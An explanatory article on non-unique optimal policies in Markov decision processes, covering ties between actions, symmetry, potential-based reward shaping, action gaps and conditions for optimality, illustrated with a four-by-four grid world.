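# Non-unique optimal policies and tie-breaking in planning

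## Grid worlds, policies and what makes a policy optimal

An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the highest possible average reward in a given task. Finding one is the usual aim in planning, where a program works out what to do from a model of the task, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns what to do from trial and reward. Many tasks have more than one optimal policy, and these policies can produce visibly different behaviour, so knowing that an agent behaves optimally is not always enough to predict what it will do. When two actions tie for the highest value, something other than the reward, perhaps a line of code or a random number, decides between them.

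A four-by-four grid is enough to show the problem. The agent, which chooses the moves, starts in the bottom-left cell and has to reach the goal in the top-right cell, where the run ends. It can move up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. Every move earns a reward of −1, even a move into the outer wall, which leaves the agent where it was.

One agent goes right three times and then up three times, while another goes up first and then right. Both take six steps and earn −6. No route does better, because the goal is three columns and three rows away and each step can bring an agent only one column or one row closer. Someone who knows the grid and the reward, and knows that both agents are optimal, still has no reason to expect the first route rather than the second or any of the other eighteen six-step routes.

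### The grid as a Markov decision process

The standard model for tasks like this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which represents sequential choices using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018) use a grid like this as an example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook.

A state, s, is the situation in which the agent has to choose. On the grid, it is the agent's cell, written as (column, row), so the start is (1,1) and the goal is (4,4). An action, a, is one of the four moves. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On this grid, every transition probability is 0 or 1. For example, "right" in (1,1) always leads to (2,1). On a slippery grid, the same move might sometimes take the agent up instead.

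"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. An agent in (3,3) therefore faces the same remaining problem however it got there. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

The reward, r(s, a), is a number received after each action. Here it is −1 for every action until the agent reaches the goal, where the episode ends. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A reward of −1 per step follows that advice, since shorter routes receive a higher total reward and routes of equal length receive the same total.

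The return is the total reward of a run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Tasks that never end usually need a γ below 1, because otherwise the sum of rewards can grow without limit. The grid task ends, so γ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum. The two agents would still have equal returns with discounting. With γ = 0.9, each gets about −4.69, because both receive the same six rewards in the same order.

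A policy, π, is a rule that gives either an action in every state (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each action in every state (a stochastic policy). The first agent's policy could be "go right; in the last column, go up". The second agent's could be "go up; in the top row, go right". Both rules also cover cells that neither agent visits from the start, such as (2,3), where the first rule gives "right" and the second gives "up". A third agent might toss a coin wherever both moves bring it closer to the goal. Its route would vary from run to run, but its return would always be −6.

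### Working back from the goal

The definition of an optimal policy relies on the value of a state. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal value of a state is the highest optimal action value available in it, so V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a).

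Writing out Q* gives the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best expected total from a state comes from choosing the action that maximizes the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted best total from the next state. On the grid, with deterministic moves and γ = 1, a cell's value is −1 plus the highest value among the cells reachable in one move, so we can calculate the values by working back from the goal.

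The agent receives no further rewards after reaching the goal, so V*(4,4) = 0. In (3,4), just left of the goal, "right" gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, so its Q* is −1. Every other move there uses a step without bringing the agent closer, so V*(3,4) = −1. By the same reasoning, V*(4,3) = −1 just below the goal.

The cell (3,3) is diagonally below the goal. "Up" leads to (3,4) and "right" leads to (4,3). Each move has a reward of −1 and each of these cells has a value of −1, so both actions have a Q* of −2. "Left" and "down" lead to cells that are three steps from the goal, and each has a Q* of −4. "Up" and "right" are therefore tied for the maximum.

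The same calculation, carried on to the start, fills the grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 (goal) |
| Row 3 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Row 1 | −6 (start) | −5 | −4 | −3 |

Each entry is minus the number of steps remaining. "Up" and "right" tie in all nine cells below the top row and to the left of the last column. In the top row and the last column, only one move is best.

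Once Q* is known, we can get an optimal policy by taking an action with the largest Q* in each state. This is usually written π*(s) = arg max Q*(s, a), though more than one action can attain the maximum, as two do in (3,3). A program that has to output a single move then needs a further rule to pick one. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on computing optimal values by repeated use of Bellman's equation, calls the result a "tie-broken" greedy policy, where "greedy" means that the policy takes whichever action currently has the highest value.

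### One set of best values, many policies

V* is unique even where the optimal policy is not. Bellman (1954) made this distinction, describing the maximum return as unique but an optimal policy as "not necessarily unique". V* is unique almost by definition, because V*(s) is the largest value any policy attains from state s, and there is only one largest value, however many policies attain it.

In a finite MDP with discounting, V* is the only solution to Bellman's equation, so solving the equation gives the optimal values. Without discounting, uniqueness needs further conditions, which Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, take from earlier work by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. There must be a single goal state where the process stops. Some deterministic policy must be certain to reach it from every state, and any deterministic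 policy that can fail to reach it must have a value of minus infinity from at least one state.

The running grid meets these conditions because the goal can be reached from every cell and an agent that wanders forever receives −1 at every step. If the step reward were zero, the grid would not meet them, and the equation would have more than one solution. A table of zeros would solve it, but so would a table with 5 in every cell except the goal, because each of those cells would have a neighbour worth 5 and the reward for moving there would be 0.

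By the usual definition, an optimal policy achieves the best value from every state, which is stricter than earning −6 from the start. Suppose the first agent's rule said "down" in the top-left corner, a cell it never visits. The agent would still earn −6 from the start, but its policy would not be optimal, because an agent placed in that corner would waste two steps. Even under this stricter definition, 512 deterministic policies on this small grid are optimal. Some randomized policies are optimal too, but they are never necessary. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

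### Moves, policies and cells visited

"The solution is not unique" can refer to the sequence of actions, the policy, or the pattern of states that the agent visits. The two agents at the beginning differ in all three, but two agents can easily differ in only some of them.

Changing the first agent's policy in one cell, (2,3), from "right" to "up" gives a different policy that is also optimal. The agent travels along the bottom row and never enters (2,3), so it makes the same moves through the same cells under both policies, and you can't tell them apart by watching runs from the start.

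Different moves can also lead to the same cell. Sutton and Barto's five-by-five grid contains a cell A from which all four moves earn +10 and take the agent to the same cell, A′. All four actions tie there, and an observer who records only positions cannot tell which one the agent took. This cannot happen on the optimal routes of the running grid, where "up" and "right" always lead to different cells.

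A single stochastic policy produces many routes, so *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) draws policy and visits separately on the same map. Each cell shows the actions that the inferred policies take there, and the darkness of its centre shows how many runs passed through. On a flat grid, several actions per cell have non-zero probability, and the runs spread evenly over the cells.

Maximising expected return gives no reason to prefer or avoid such a spread. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns training image generators and robot controllers, makes the general point that when several trajectories earn the same maximal reward, the objective does not distinguish between putting all the probability on one and dividing it among them. On the grid, the agent that always follows the bottom row and the agent that tosses coins are equally optimal, but someone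 who has seen each of them once can perfectly predict only the first.

### Exact ties, near ties and policies without a ranking

In an exact tie, two or more actions in a state share the highest Q*. *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) expresses this through the advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which measures how far an action falls short of the best. If two actions both have an advantage of zero, the agent is indifferent between them. In (3,3) the advantages are 0 for "up" and "right" and −2 for "left" and "down". The equality between "left" and "down" doesn't affect an optimal agent's choice, because it takes neither. Whole action sequences can tie in the same sense, as the two six-step routes do.

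A near tie differs from an exact tie, although the two can look the same from a program's behavior. Two actions are nearly tied when their values differ by less than the error in their estimates. Suppose that the step from the start up to (1,2) has a reward of −1.01 instead of −1. "Up" at the start is now worth −6.01 and "right" is worth −6, so "right" is the only optimal first move, and a planner with the exact numbers will find it. A learning program whose estimates are off by 0.05 may well rank "up" first after one training run and "right" first after another. Enough additional data would show that "right" is better. In an exact tie, more data can't show which action is better because neither is, but noisy estimates of the two values will usually differ. On the original grid, where both actions are worth −6, a program that has learned −5.98 for "up" and −6.03 for "right" will go up every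 time.

Near ties also differ from deliberate tolerance. An ε-optimal policy is one whose value falls short of the optimum by no more than a chosen margin ε. *What are my options?* (2025) uses this definition to look for alternative policies that are good enough and take clearly different routes, so that a user can see what else an agent could have done. Here ε sets how much loss is acceptable, even if that loss is measurable, whereas the margin in a near tie comes from the limits of the estimates.

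Some pairs of policies cannot be ranked, even as equal. One policy is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high in every state, and *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this gives only a partial ordering. For example, suppose the first agent's policy has the mistaken "down" in the top-left corner, as before, and the second agent's policy has a matching mistake, "left" in the bottom-right corner. The first policy then earns −5 from the top-left corner and −3 from the bottom-right, while the second earns −3 and −5. Neither policy's value is at least as high as the other's in every state, so the definition does not rank them, even though both still earn −6 from the start.

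Two policies can be incomparable, with each better than the other in some state, only if neither is optimal, because an optimal policy is by definition at least as good as every other in every state. Two actions in the same state are always comparable because their Q* values are single numbers. Even if speed and safety, say, have no common measure, that difficulty doesn't arise inside an MDP, because whoever wrote the reward has already put both on one scale.

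## Why different action sequences earn the same total reward

Every shortest route across the four-by-four grid consists of three moves right and three moves up, which can be ordered in C(6,3) = 20 ways. Several features of a task can produce ties like the one between these 20 routes. Knowing which feature is responsible helps predict whether the tie will remain when the task changes, for example if entering one cell earns less reward or the floor becomes slippery.

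### Moves whose order does not matter

From any of the nine cells with a tie, "right, up" and "up, right" both lead to the same cell in two steps. An agent can therefore swap two neighbouring moves in its plan without changing its destination or total reward. Repeated swaps can turn any shortest route into any other. Ties also occur outside grids. For example, a robot that has to close a door and switch off a lamp has two equally good plans if either order takes the same effort.

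The number of tied routes grows quickly with the size of the grid, and the number of optimal policies grows even faster. A 10 by 10 grid has C(18,9) = 48,620 shortest routes. On the small grid, nine cells each offer a free choice between two moves, so there are 2⁹ = 512 deterministic optimal policies. The 10 by 10 grid has 81 such cells, so it has 2⁸¹ deterministic optimal policies, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴.

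There are more optimal policies than optimal routes because a policy also chooses an action in cells that its route never visits. The route along the bottom row passes through three of the nine cells with a tie. Either tied action is optimal in each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 optimal policies produce this route. A staircase that alternates "right" and "up" passes through five of the nine, which leaves four cells and 2⁴ = 16 optimal policies.

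Swapping two consecutive moves changes exactly one cell on the route. From (2,1), "up, right" passes through (2,2), while "right, up" passes through (3,1). The two orders tie only if entering either cell gives the same reward. Suppose the reward for entering (2,2) is now 0.5 lower. Two paths lead from the start at (1,1) to (2,2), and six lead from there to the goal, so 12 of the 20 routes become worse. The other eight still earn −6. The ties in (2,1) and (1,2) disappear because one of the two moves from each now leads to the lower reward at (2,2). Seven ties remain, so there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic optimal policies.

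Four of the eight remaining routes begin "right, right" and the other four begin "up, up". You can't get from one group to the other by swapping neighbouring moves without going through a route that crosses (2,2), so these swaps no longer explain why the two groups earn the same total reward.

### Symmetry

The explanation is that the grid looks the same after a reflection in the diagonal from start to goal. A symmetry of an MDP is a relabelling of its states and actions that leaves the transition probabilities and rewards unchanged. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a formal definition for teams of agents that each see only part of their situation. For a single agent that sees its state, the definition reduces to two conditions on a one-to-one relabelling φ:

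P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and r(φ(s), φ(a)) = r(s, a)

On the running grid, φ swaps column numbers with row numbers, "up" with "right", and "left" with "down". This relabelling doesn't change the task, so Q*(φ(s), φ(a)) = Q*(s, a). In a cell on the diagonal, φ leaves the agent where it is but turns "up" into "right", so those two actions must have the same value. The extra penalty preserves the symmetry because its cell, (2,2), lies on the diagonal. If the penalty were on (2,1) instead, φ would no longer be a symmetry, "up" would be the only optimal first move, and ten optimal routes would remain.

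A symmetry always turns an optimal policy into an optimal policy, possibly the same one, but it doesn't always produce a tie for the best action. Hu and colleagues use the example of a robot in a room with the goal in the middle, where we can flip the room left to right, top to bottom, or both. If the robot is directly below the goal, the left-right flip shows that moving left and moving right have equal values, but the best move is straight up. If we add a short wall between the robot and the goal, centred on the line between them, the routes around the left and right of the wall tie for best.

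If the floor is slippery, only the ties that come from symmetry remain. Suppose that "right" takes the agent up one time in five and "up" takes it right one time in five, with "left" and "down" slipping into each other in the same way. In the last column, a slip to the right hits the wall and wastes a step, so each step up takes 1.25 attempts on average. Slips upwards have the same effect on steps right in the top row, so it is better to stay away from both walls. In (2,3), "right" has an expected return of −3.3 and "up" has −3.45, because "up" usually takes the agent into the top row. All six ties off the diagonal break in favour of the move towards the diagonal. The reflection still guarantees the ties in (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), so eight of the 512 deterministic optimal policies remain optimal.

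If every move instead fails one time in five and leaves the agent in place, all nine ties remain, because each step takes 1.25 attempts on average in any direction. If "up" sometimes slips right but "right" never slips, the reflection is no longer a symmetry, and even the diagonal ties can break. In (3,3), for example, "up" is then worth −2.05 and "right" −2.25.

Symmetry can make a task easier to solve. On the running grid, a planner could compute values for the ten cells on or below the diagonal and copy the rest. But symmetry can also make it harder for two agents to coordinate. In a game that Hu and colleagues describe, two strangers each pick one of ten levers and receive a point if they pick the same one. All ten levers are equivalent, so the strangers can only choose at random and will match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, it becomes the best choice, because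 it is the only lever that both players can single out. Pairs of agents trained together to maximise their joint reward learned to pick one of the levers worth 1, but they failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs.

### Actions with the same effect

Two actions can tie because they do the same thing, as the four moves do in cell A of Sutton and Barto's grid. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call two actions equivalent in a state if they have the same transition probabilities there. If the reward depends only on which states the agent visits, equivalent actions tie under every such reward function.

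Suppose we give the agent on the grid in the running example a fifth action, "hop right", which does exactly what "right" does. There are still 20 shortest routes through the cells, but each includes three moves to the right that the agent can make in two ways, so the number of optimal action sequences rises to 20 × 2³ = 160. The number of deterministic optimal policies rises from 512 to 3⁹ × 2³ = 157,464, because nine cells now have three best actions and three cells in the top row have two.

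Duplicate actions are common. A game controller may have buttons that do nothing in most situations, and a program may accept several commands that have the same result. Turner and colleagues construct an extreme case, an environment with 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. In one of its states, all but two of the actions lead to the same next state. If that is the best state to reach, nearly every action is optimal.

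### Rewards that arrive only at the end

Many tasks reward only the outcome. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and nothing along the way, so a win in 20 moves earns the same as a win in 80. Suppose the grid in the running example gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. Without discounting, every route that reaches the goal earns 10, however many detours it contains, so infinitely many routes tie. As the next section explains, even endless wandering can look optimal when steps carry no penalty.

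Discounting restores the preference for short routes. With γ = 0.9, a six-step route earns 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90, and a seven-step route, which might include one bump into a wall, earns about 5.31. The 20 shortest routes still tie because they all reach the goal in six steps. Nine cells still have two optimal actions each, so there are again 2⁹ = 512 deterministic optimal policies.

Discounting does break ties between routes that earn equal rewards at different times. Suppose every step on the running grid again earns −1, and entering (2,1) or (1,3) earns a bonus of 0.5. No shortest route passes through both cells. Without discounting, a shortest route through either one earns −5.5. With γ = 0.9, the bonus at (2,1) comes on the first step and counts in full. The bonus at (1,3) comes on the second step and counts as only 0.45, so "right" becomes the only optimal first move.

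### Rewards that cancel along the way

Some rewards vary from step to step but add up to the same total on every route. A hiker who walks from a valley to a summit gains the same net height by any path, because every descent has to be climbed again. If a task gives the agent one point for each metre of ascent and subtracts one for each metre of descent, the total depends only on the heights of the two endpoints.

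Designers use rewards of this form to guide learning programs. The practice of adding extra rewards for guidance is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which plays the part of height. A step from s to s′ then earns an additional reward

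F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run that goes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If we set the potential of the goal to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot change because it doesn't choose where it starts. Shaping therefore lowers the Q* of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it neither creates nor breaks ties between actions.

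In the running grid example, we might take Φ to be minus the number of steps remaining. Without discounting, a step towards the goal then earns an extra 1 and a step away from it loses 1, so every route from the start to the goal collects 6 in extra reward, whatever detours it makes. The 20 shortest routes now earn −6 + 6 = 0 and an eight-step route earns −8 + 6 = −2, so the ranking hasn't changed. The task is easier for a learning program, though, because each good move now earns 0 and each wasted move earns a negative reward, which lets the program spot a mistake immediately.

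The potential can be any function of the state. If (2,2) has a potential of 100 and all other cells have 0, the agent receives 100 on entering that cell and loses 100 on leaving it, so all 20 routes still tie. The penalty of 0.5 in the earlier example broke ties because the agent didn't regain the 0.5 on leaving the cell.

Far more routes would tie if the rewards for progress were the only rewards on the grid. Suppose an agent starts six steps from the goal and receives 1 for each step closer and −1 for each step away, with no penalty per step and no discounting. It earns 6 on every route that reaches the goal, however long, because each step away cancels a step closer.

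Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change to it may make a suboptimal policy look optimal unless we know more about the MDP. They trace some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that don't come from a potential. In one case, a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a reward for progress and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly. On the running grid, a bonus of 3 for each step closer with no charge for stepping back would have the same effect, since each pair of steps back and forth would earn 3 − 2 = 1.

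*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that potential-based shaping preserves the whole set of optimal policies under any transition dynamics, so observing an optimal agent cannot reveal whether its reward included a shaping term. Shaping may still influence which optimal policy a program learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but takes its initial value estimates from the potential. A potential that is higher near the left edge of the grid could therefore make the program favor those cells early in training and settle on a route along that edge.

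### Do random rewards make ties negligible?

One might object that all these examples depend on carefully chosen numbers. If we drew the rewards at random, two routes would almost never have exactly the same total. The objection can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. From a given start, each policy determines how often the agent can expect to visit each state, counting later visits for less. We can write these expected visits as a list of numbers, f. If rewards depend only on the state, the return is f · r, which means multiplying each state's reward by its expected visits and adding up the results.
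2. Two policies with different lists, f and f′, tie only if the rewards satisfy the equation (f − f′) · r = 0.
3. The rewards that satisfy this equation form a flat slice through the space of all possible rewards, like a line in a plane. A random draw from a continuous distribution over the whole space has probability 0 of landing exactly on the slice.
4. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, and therefore finitely many slices. The probability of landing on any of them is still 0.
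5. The rewards in real tasks are like random draws of this kind.

The conclusion is that ties are a curiosity of textbook examples and we can ignore them.

Turner and colleagues prove the mathematical part of this argument as a lemma in a paper on whether optimal policies tend to keep options open. For any finite set of lists and any continuous distribution over rewards, the probability that more than one list attains the maximum is 0. If we added a separate random amount between −0.001 and 0.001 to the reward for entering each cell of the example grid, exactly one of the 20 routes would be best with probability 1.

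The lemma makes the optimal pattern of visits unique, but more than one policy can produce that pattern. Even with random rewards, "right" and "hop right" tie because they lead to the same cell and so to the same visits. If a policy only has to be optimal from the starting cell, it can also take any action in cells it never visits.

The more serious problem is the claim that real rewards resemble random draws. People usually write rewards by hand, and they like round numbers. They give −1 for each step or 1 for a win, and they treat similar states alike because they have no reason to distinguish them. Turner and colleagues note that some of the reward functions they count may be more likely to be specified than others. Even when rewards are chosen at random from a set of round numbers, ties have a substantial probability. If each cell's entry cost is a random whole number from 1 to 10, "up"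 and "right" tie in (3,3) whenever (3,4) and (4,3) have the same cost, which happens one time in ten.

Drawing rewards from a continuous distribution doesn't guarantee that ties break. If we draw one random positive step cost and use it everywhere, all 20 routes still tie. They also tie if we keep the cost at 1 and add shaping rewards from a random potential. Both procedures only produce rewards in a lower-dimensional subset of the reward space where the routes always tie. The lemma requires a distribution that spreads over the whole space, with enough independent variation between cells to break the ties.

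The argument is sound for rewards that vary continuously and independently from state to state, as measured fuel costs might, but it does not show that exact ties are rare in tasks that people design. Even where it applies, it rules out only exact equality, and two routes whose total rewards differ by a millionth of a point can be as hard to tell apart in practice as two that tie exactly.

### The action gap

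The usual measure of how close a state is to a tie is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) uses this definition. In (3,3) on the running grid, "up" and "right" tie, so the action gap is 0. If the reward for entering (3,4) is 0.01 lower, the gap becomes 0.01.

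Some authors leave exact ties out of the definition. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the gap as the difference between the best value and the highest value among the actions that are not best. The gap in (3,3) is then 2, because "left" and "down" each fall short of the best value by 2. The paper uses the smallest such gap across all states to bound how much data a learning algorithm needs. Ignoring ties makes sense here because an algorithm that only has to find some optimal policy doesn't need to separate two optimal actions.

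A small positive gap in expected return is harder to detect. Suppose the returns from individual runs have a standard deviation of 1. The average of n runs then has a standard error of 1/√n, so reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 runs. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

Random rewards can produce many small gaps between routes' totals. If the costs of entering (3,4) and (4,3) are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, they are equal with probability 0, but they are within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.19. Larger grids have many more routes with nearly equal totals. On the 10-by-10 grid with such costs, the totals of the 48,620 shortest routes differ by at most 17. The average gap between neighbouring totals is therefore less than 0.0004, although gaps tend to be wider among the very best routes.

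When two actions are nearly tied, choosing the worse one once loses little reward, but choosing it repeatedly can lose much more. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a small action gap makes a program more likely to confuse the two actions but also makes the resulting loss small. *Issues concerning realizability* objects that the action gap measures the loss from departing from the best action just once, whereas a program with the wrong policy repeats its error each time it returns to the state. For example, suppose a task has a single state, continues forever with γ = 0.99, and offers two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.99. Taking the worse action once loses 0.01, while taking it every time loses 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The paper therefore proposes a "policy gap", which compares the value of a policy in a state with the values of the policies that choose differently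 there, and which is 1 in this example.

Small gaps between action values matter most when a program simply picks the action with the highest estimated value. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the Bellman update to widen these gaps while preserving optimality. In its experiments, gap size was central to how well such programs performed with approximate values, and widening the gaps could improve performance significantly.

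## The set of optimal policies and what its members share

The grid in the running example has 512 deterministic optimal policies and infinitely many randomised ones. They produce different routes, but they all take only actions with the highest Q*. In a finite MDP with discounting, a policy is optimal exactly when it does this. Without discounting, a policy can do this and still receive no reward.

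### Mixing tied actions

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that a policy in a finite discounted MDP is optimal from every state if and only if, in each state, every action it takes with positive probability maximizes Q*. His proof uses the fact that Bellman's equation for a fixed policy has only one solution. A telescoping sum, like the one used for reward shaping, also proves this in a few lines.

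Recall that the advantage of an action is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). Since Q*(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state, the expected reward at step t is

E[r(s_t, a_t)] = E[V*(s_t) + A*(s_t, a_t) − γV*(s_{t+1})]

If we multiply this by γ^t and add up the first n steps, the V* terms cancel in pairs, apart from the first and the last:

expected return over n steps = V*(s₀) + E[Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t)] − γⁿ E[V*(s_n)]

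The optimal values in a finite discounted MDP are bounded, so the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. That leaves

V^π(s₀) = V*(s₀) + E[Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t)]

A policy's value therefore falls short of the best value by the size of the discounted total of its actions' advantages. No advantage is positive, so the total is zero only if the agent never takes an action with a negative advantage. A policy that is optimal from every state must avoid such actions in every state, because any state can be the starting state.

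This argument doesn't require the agent to choose the same way each time. It can choose among tied actions at random, alternate between them, or let the choice depend on how it reached the cell. Grand-Clément points out that it is therefore wrong in general to speak of "the" optimal policy.

We can also combine optimal policies state by state. A policy that takes the actions of one optimal policy in some cells and those of another in the rest is also optimal. On the running grid, an optimal policy can go up with any probability from 0 to 1 in each of the nine cells with a tie. We can picture these policies as a nine-dimensional cube with the 512 deterministic ones at its corners. The cube is convex, meaning that the average of any two points in it is also in it. Grand-Clément proves that the set of policies that are optimal from every state is always convex.

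The grid in the running example has no discounting, but the test still works there. An agent that takes only best moves reaches the goal within six steps, and after that the last term in the sum is zero.

### Optimality from a single start

Combining choices from policies that are optimal only from a fixed start may not give an optimal policy, because each policy can contain bad choices in states that the agent never visits while following it.

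Grand-Clément gives an example with two moves. Action 1 leads from the start, s₀, to s₁, and action 2 leads from s₀ to s₂. In s₁, action 1 leads to a good end state and action 2 to a bad one. In s₂, it is the other way round. An agent that always takes action 1 or always takes action 2 reaches the good end state. An agent that tosses a coin in each state reaches the bad end state half the time.

The same thing can happen on the running grid. The two flawed policies from earlier, one with a mistaken "down" in the top-left corner and the other with a mistaken "left" in the bottom-right, both earn −6 from the start. An agent that tosses a coin before each move to decide which of the two to follow reaches each of these corners with probability 1/8. Once there, it may turn back, possibly more than once, which lowers its expected return to about −6.33.

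A fourth agent could toss the coin once, before setting out, and follow the chosen policy for the whole run. It would earn −6 every time. Choosing at random between whole policies is always optimal if both are optimal from the start state, but choosing afresh in each state may not be.

Planning for a single start state can also make actions appear tied when they aren't. A linear program can compute optimal values by finding the smallest numbers v(s) such that no action in any state s is worth more than v(s). Minimising the sum of v(s) over all states gives V*. If the program minimises only the start state's number, the numbers for other states may be too high. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with γ = 0.5 and no immediate reward at the start, the first action leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0.5. The two actions are therefore worth 0.5 and 0.25. The program can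 overstate the second state's value as 1 without raising the start state's number, which makes the two actions appear tied. Choosing the second action would earn half the optimal return.

### Counting visits

We can avoid the difficulty with averages by describing an agent by how often it takes each action in each state. The state-action frequency

μ(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

is the discounted visit count from the argument about random rewards, kept separately for each action. The return is then Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a).

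Frequencies can't be negative, and the total frequency of a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states, including itself. Grand-Clément shows that the frequencies that meet these conditions are exactly those that some policy can produce. They form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and each of its corners comes from a deterministic policy.

Because the return is a linear function of μ, the optimal frequencies form a face of this polytope. If only one corner is best, every optimal policy produces the same frequencies. If two or more corners tie for best, the face is an edge or has higher dimension. Any average of optimal frequencies is also optimal, even with a single start state.

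To see why, we can average the frequencies from Grand-Clément's two policies, "always action 1" and "always action 2", then recover a policy by dividing each μ(s, a) by the total frequency of state s. An agent following this new policy takes each action half the time in s₀, always takes action 1 in s₁ and always takes action 2 in s₂. It reaches the good end state every time, because agents following the original policies never made the bad choices.

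In the running grid example, the face of optimal frequencies has 20 corners, one for each shortest route. Like the cube of policies, it has nine dimensions.

Even the frequencies do not determine which routes an agent takes. Suppose one agent divides its runs equally between "right, up, right, right, up, up" and "up, right, up, up, right, right". Both routes pass through (2,2) after two steps. A second agent swaps the moves after that point, dividing its runs equally between "right, up, up, up, right, right" and "up, right, right, right, up, up". The two agents have no route in common, yet each makes every move in every cell as often as the other does, so maps of their visits would be identical.

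### Equal means with different spreads

Q* is an expected value, so tied actions have the same mean return but may otherwise have different return distributions. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an action that pays 2 for certain and an action that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. Both have a Q* of 2, so it is optimal to take the safe action, to gamble, or to toss a fair coin between them. The standard deviation of the return is 0 for the safe action, 2 for the gamble and about 1.4 for the coin toss. The chance of earning nothing is 0, one half and one quarter, respectively.

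If the user can't afford to end up with nothing, the designer has to make the reward reflect that. For example, the reward could be the square root of each payment. The safe action would then be worth about 1.41 and the gamble 1, so the safe action would be better and the two would no longer tie.

Tied options can also have the same spread of returns. On the grid where every move fails one time in five, an agent needs six successful moves on any of the 20 shortest routes, so the number of steps has the same distribution on each. When the spreads differ, a program that learns the whole distribution of returns may have trouble converging, as the section on learning algorithms explains.

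### Tied actions that lead nowhere

Now suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, with no discounting. The agent can still reach the goal after any move, so all four actions have a Q* of 1 in each of the 15 cells outside the goal. Every policy, including "go left in every cell", therefore takes only actions with the highest Q*. But an agent that always goes left bumps into the wall at the start forever and gets a total reward of 0.

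This grid has 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, deterministic policies, and most of them fail in a similar way. A deterministic policy earns 1 from every cell only if its moves never form a loop. If we draw the moves of a loop-free policy as lines between cells, they form a tree connecting all 16 cells. A four-by-four grid has 100,352 such trees, so only about one deterministic policy in 10,700 is optimal.

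An agent that picks each of the four moves with equal probability wanders, but it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 and so earns 1. An agent that always goes left earns 0, but one that goes left 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks a random direction still eventually earns 1.

The earlier proof fails here because its last term does not vanish. With γ = 1, the expected return over n steps is V*(s₀) plus the advantages, minus E[V*(s_n)]. For the agent at the wall, every advantage is 0 and V*(s_n) stays at 1 however large n becomes, so its return is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. No single move reduces the return the agent could still get, since the goal is still available after each one, but the agent never collects the reward. A chess program may fail in the same way if it keeps putting off a win that it could force at any time.

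We therefore need a second condition. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits Dubins and Savage, and Hordijk, with a pair of conditions that are necessary and sufficient for optimality. First, the policy must be conserving, which means that it only takes actions that attain the maximum in Bellman's equation. Second, it must be equalising, which means that the expected value still to be collected shrinks to zero:

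lim γⁿ E[V*(s_n)] = 0 as n → ∞

The course notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) prove that, for non-negative rewards, a policy is optimal from a given state exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing at that state. In these notes, a thrifty policy is one that takes only conserving actions.

In a finite MDP with discounting, every policy is equalising, which is why the first condition was enough on its own. A reward of −1 per step also solves the problem, but by giving wasted moves a negative advantage, so an agent that goes round in circles violates the first condition.

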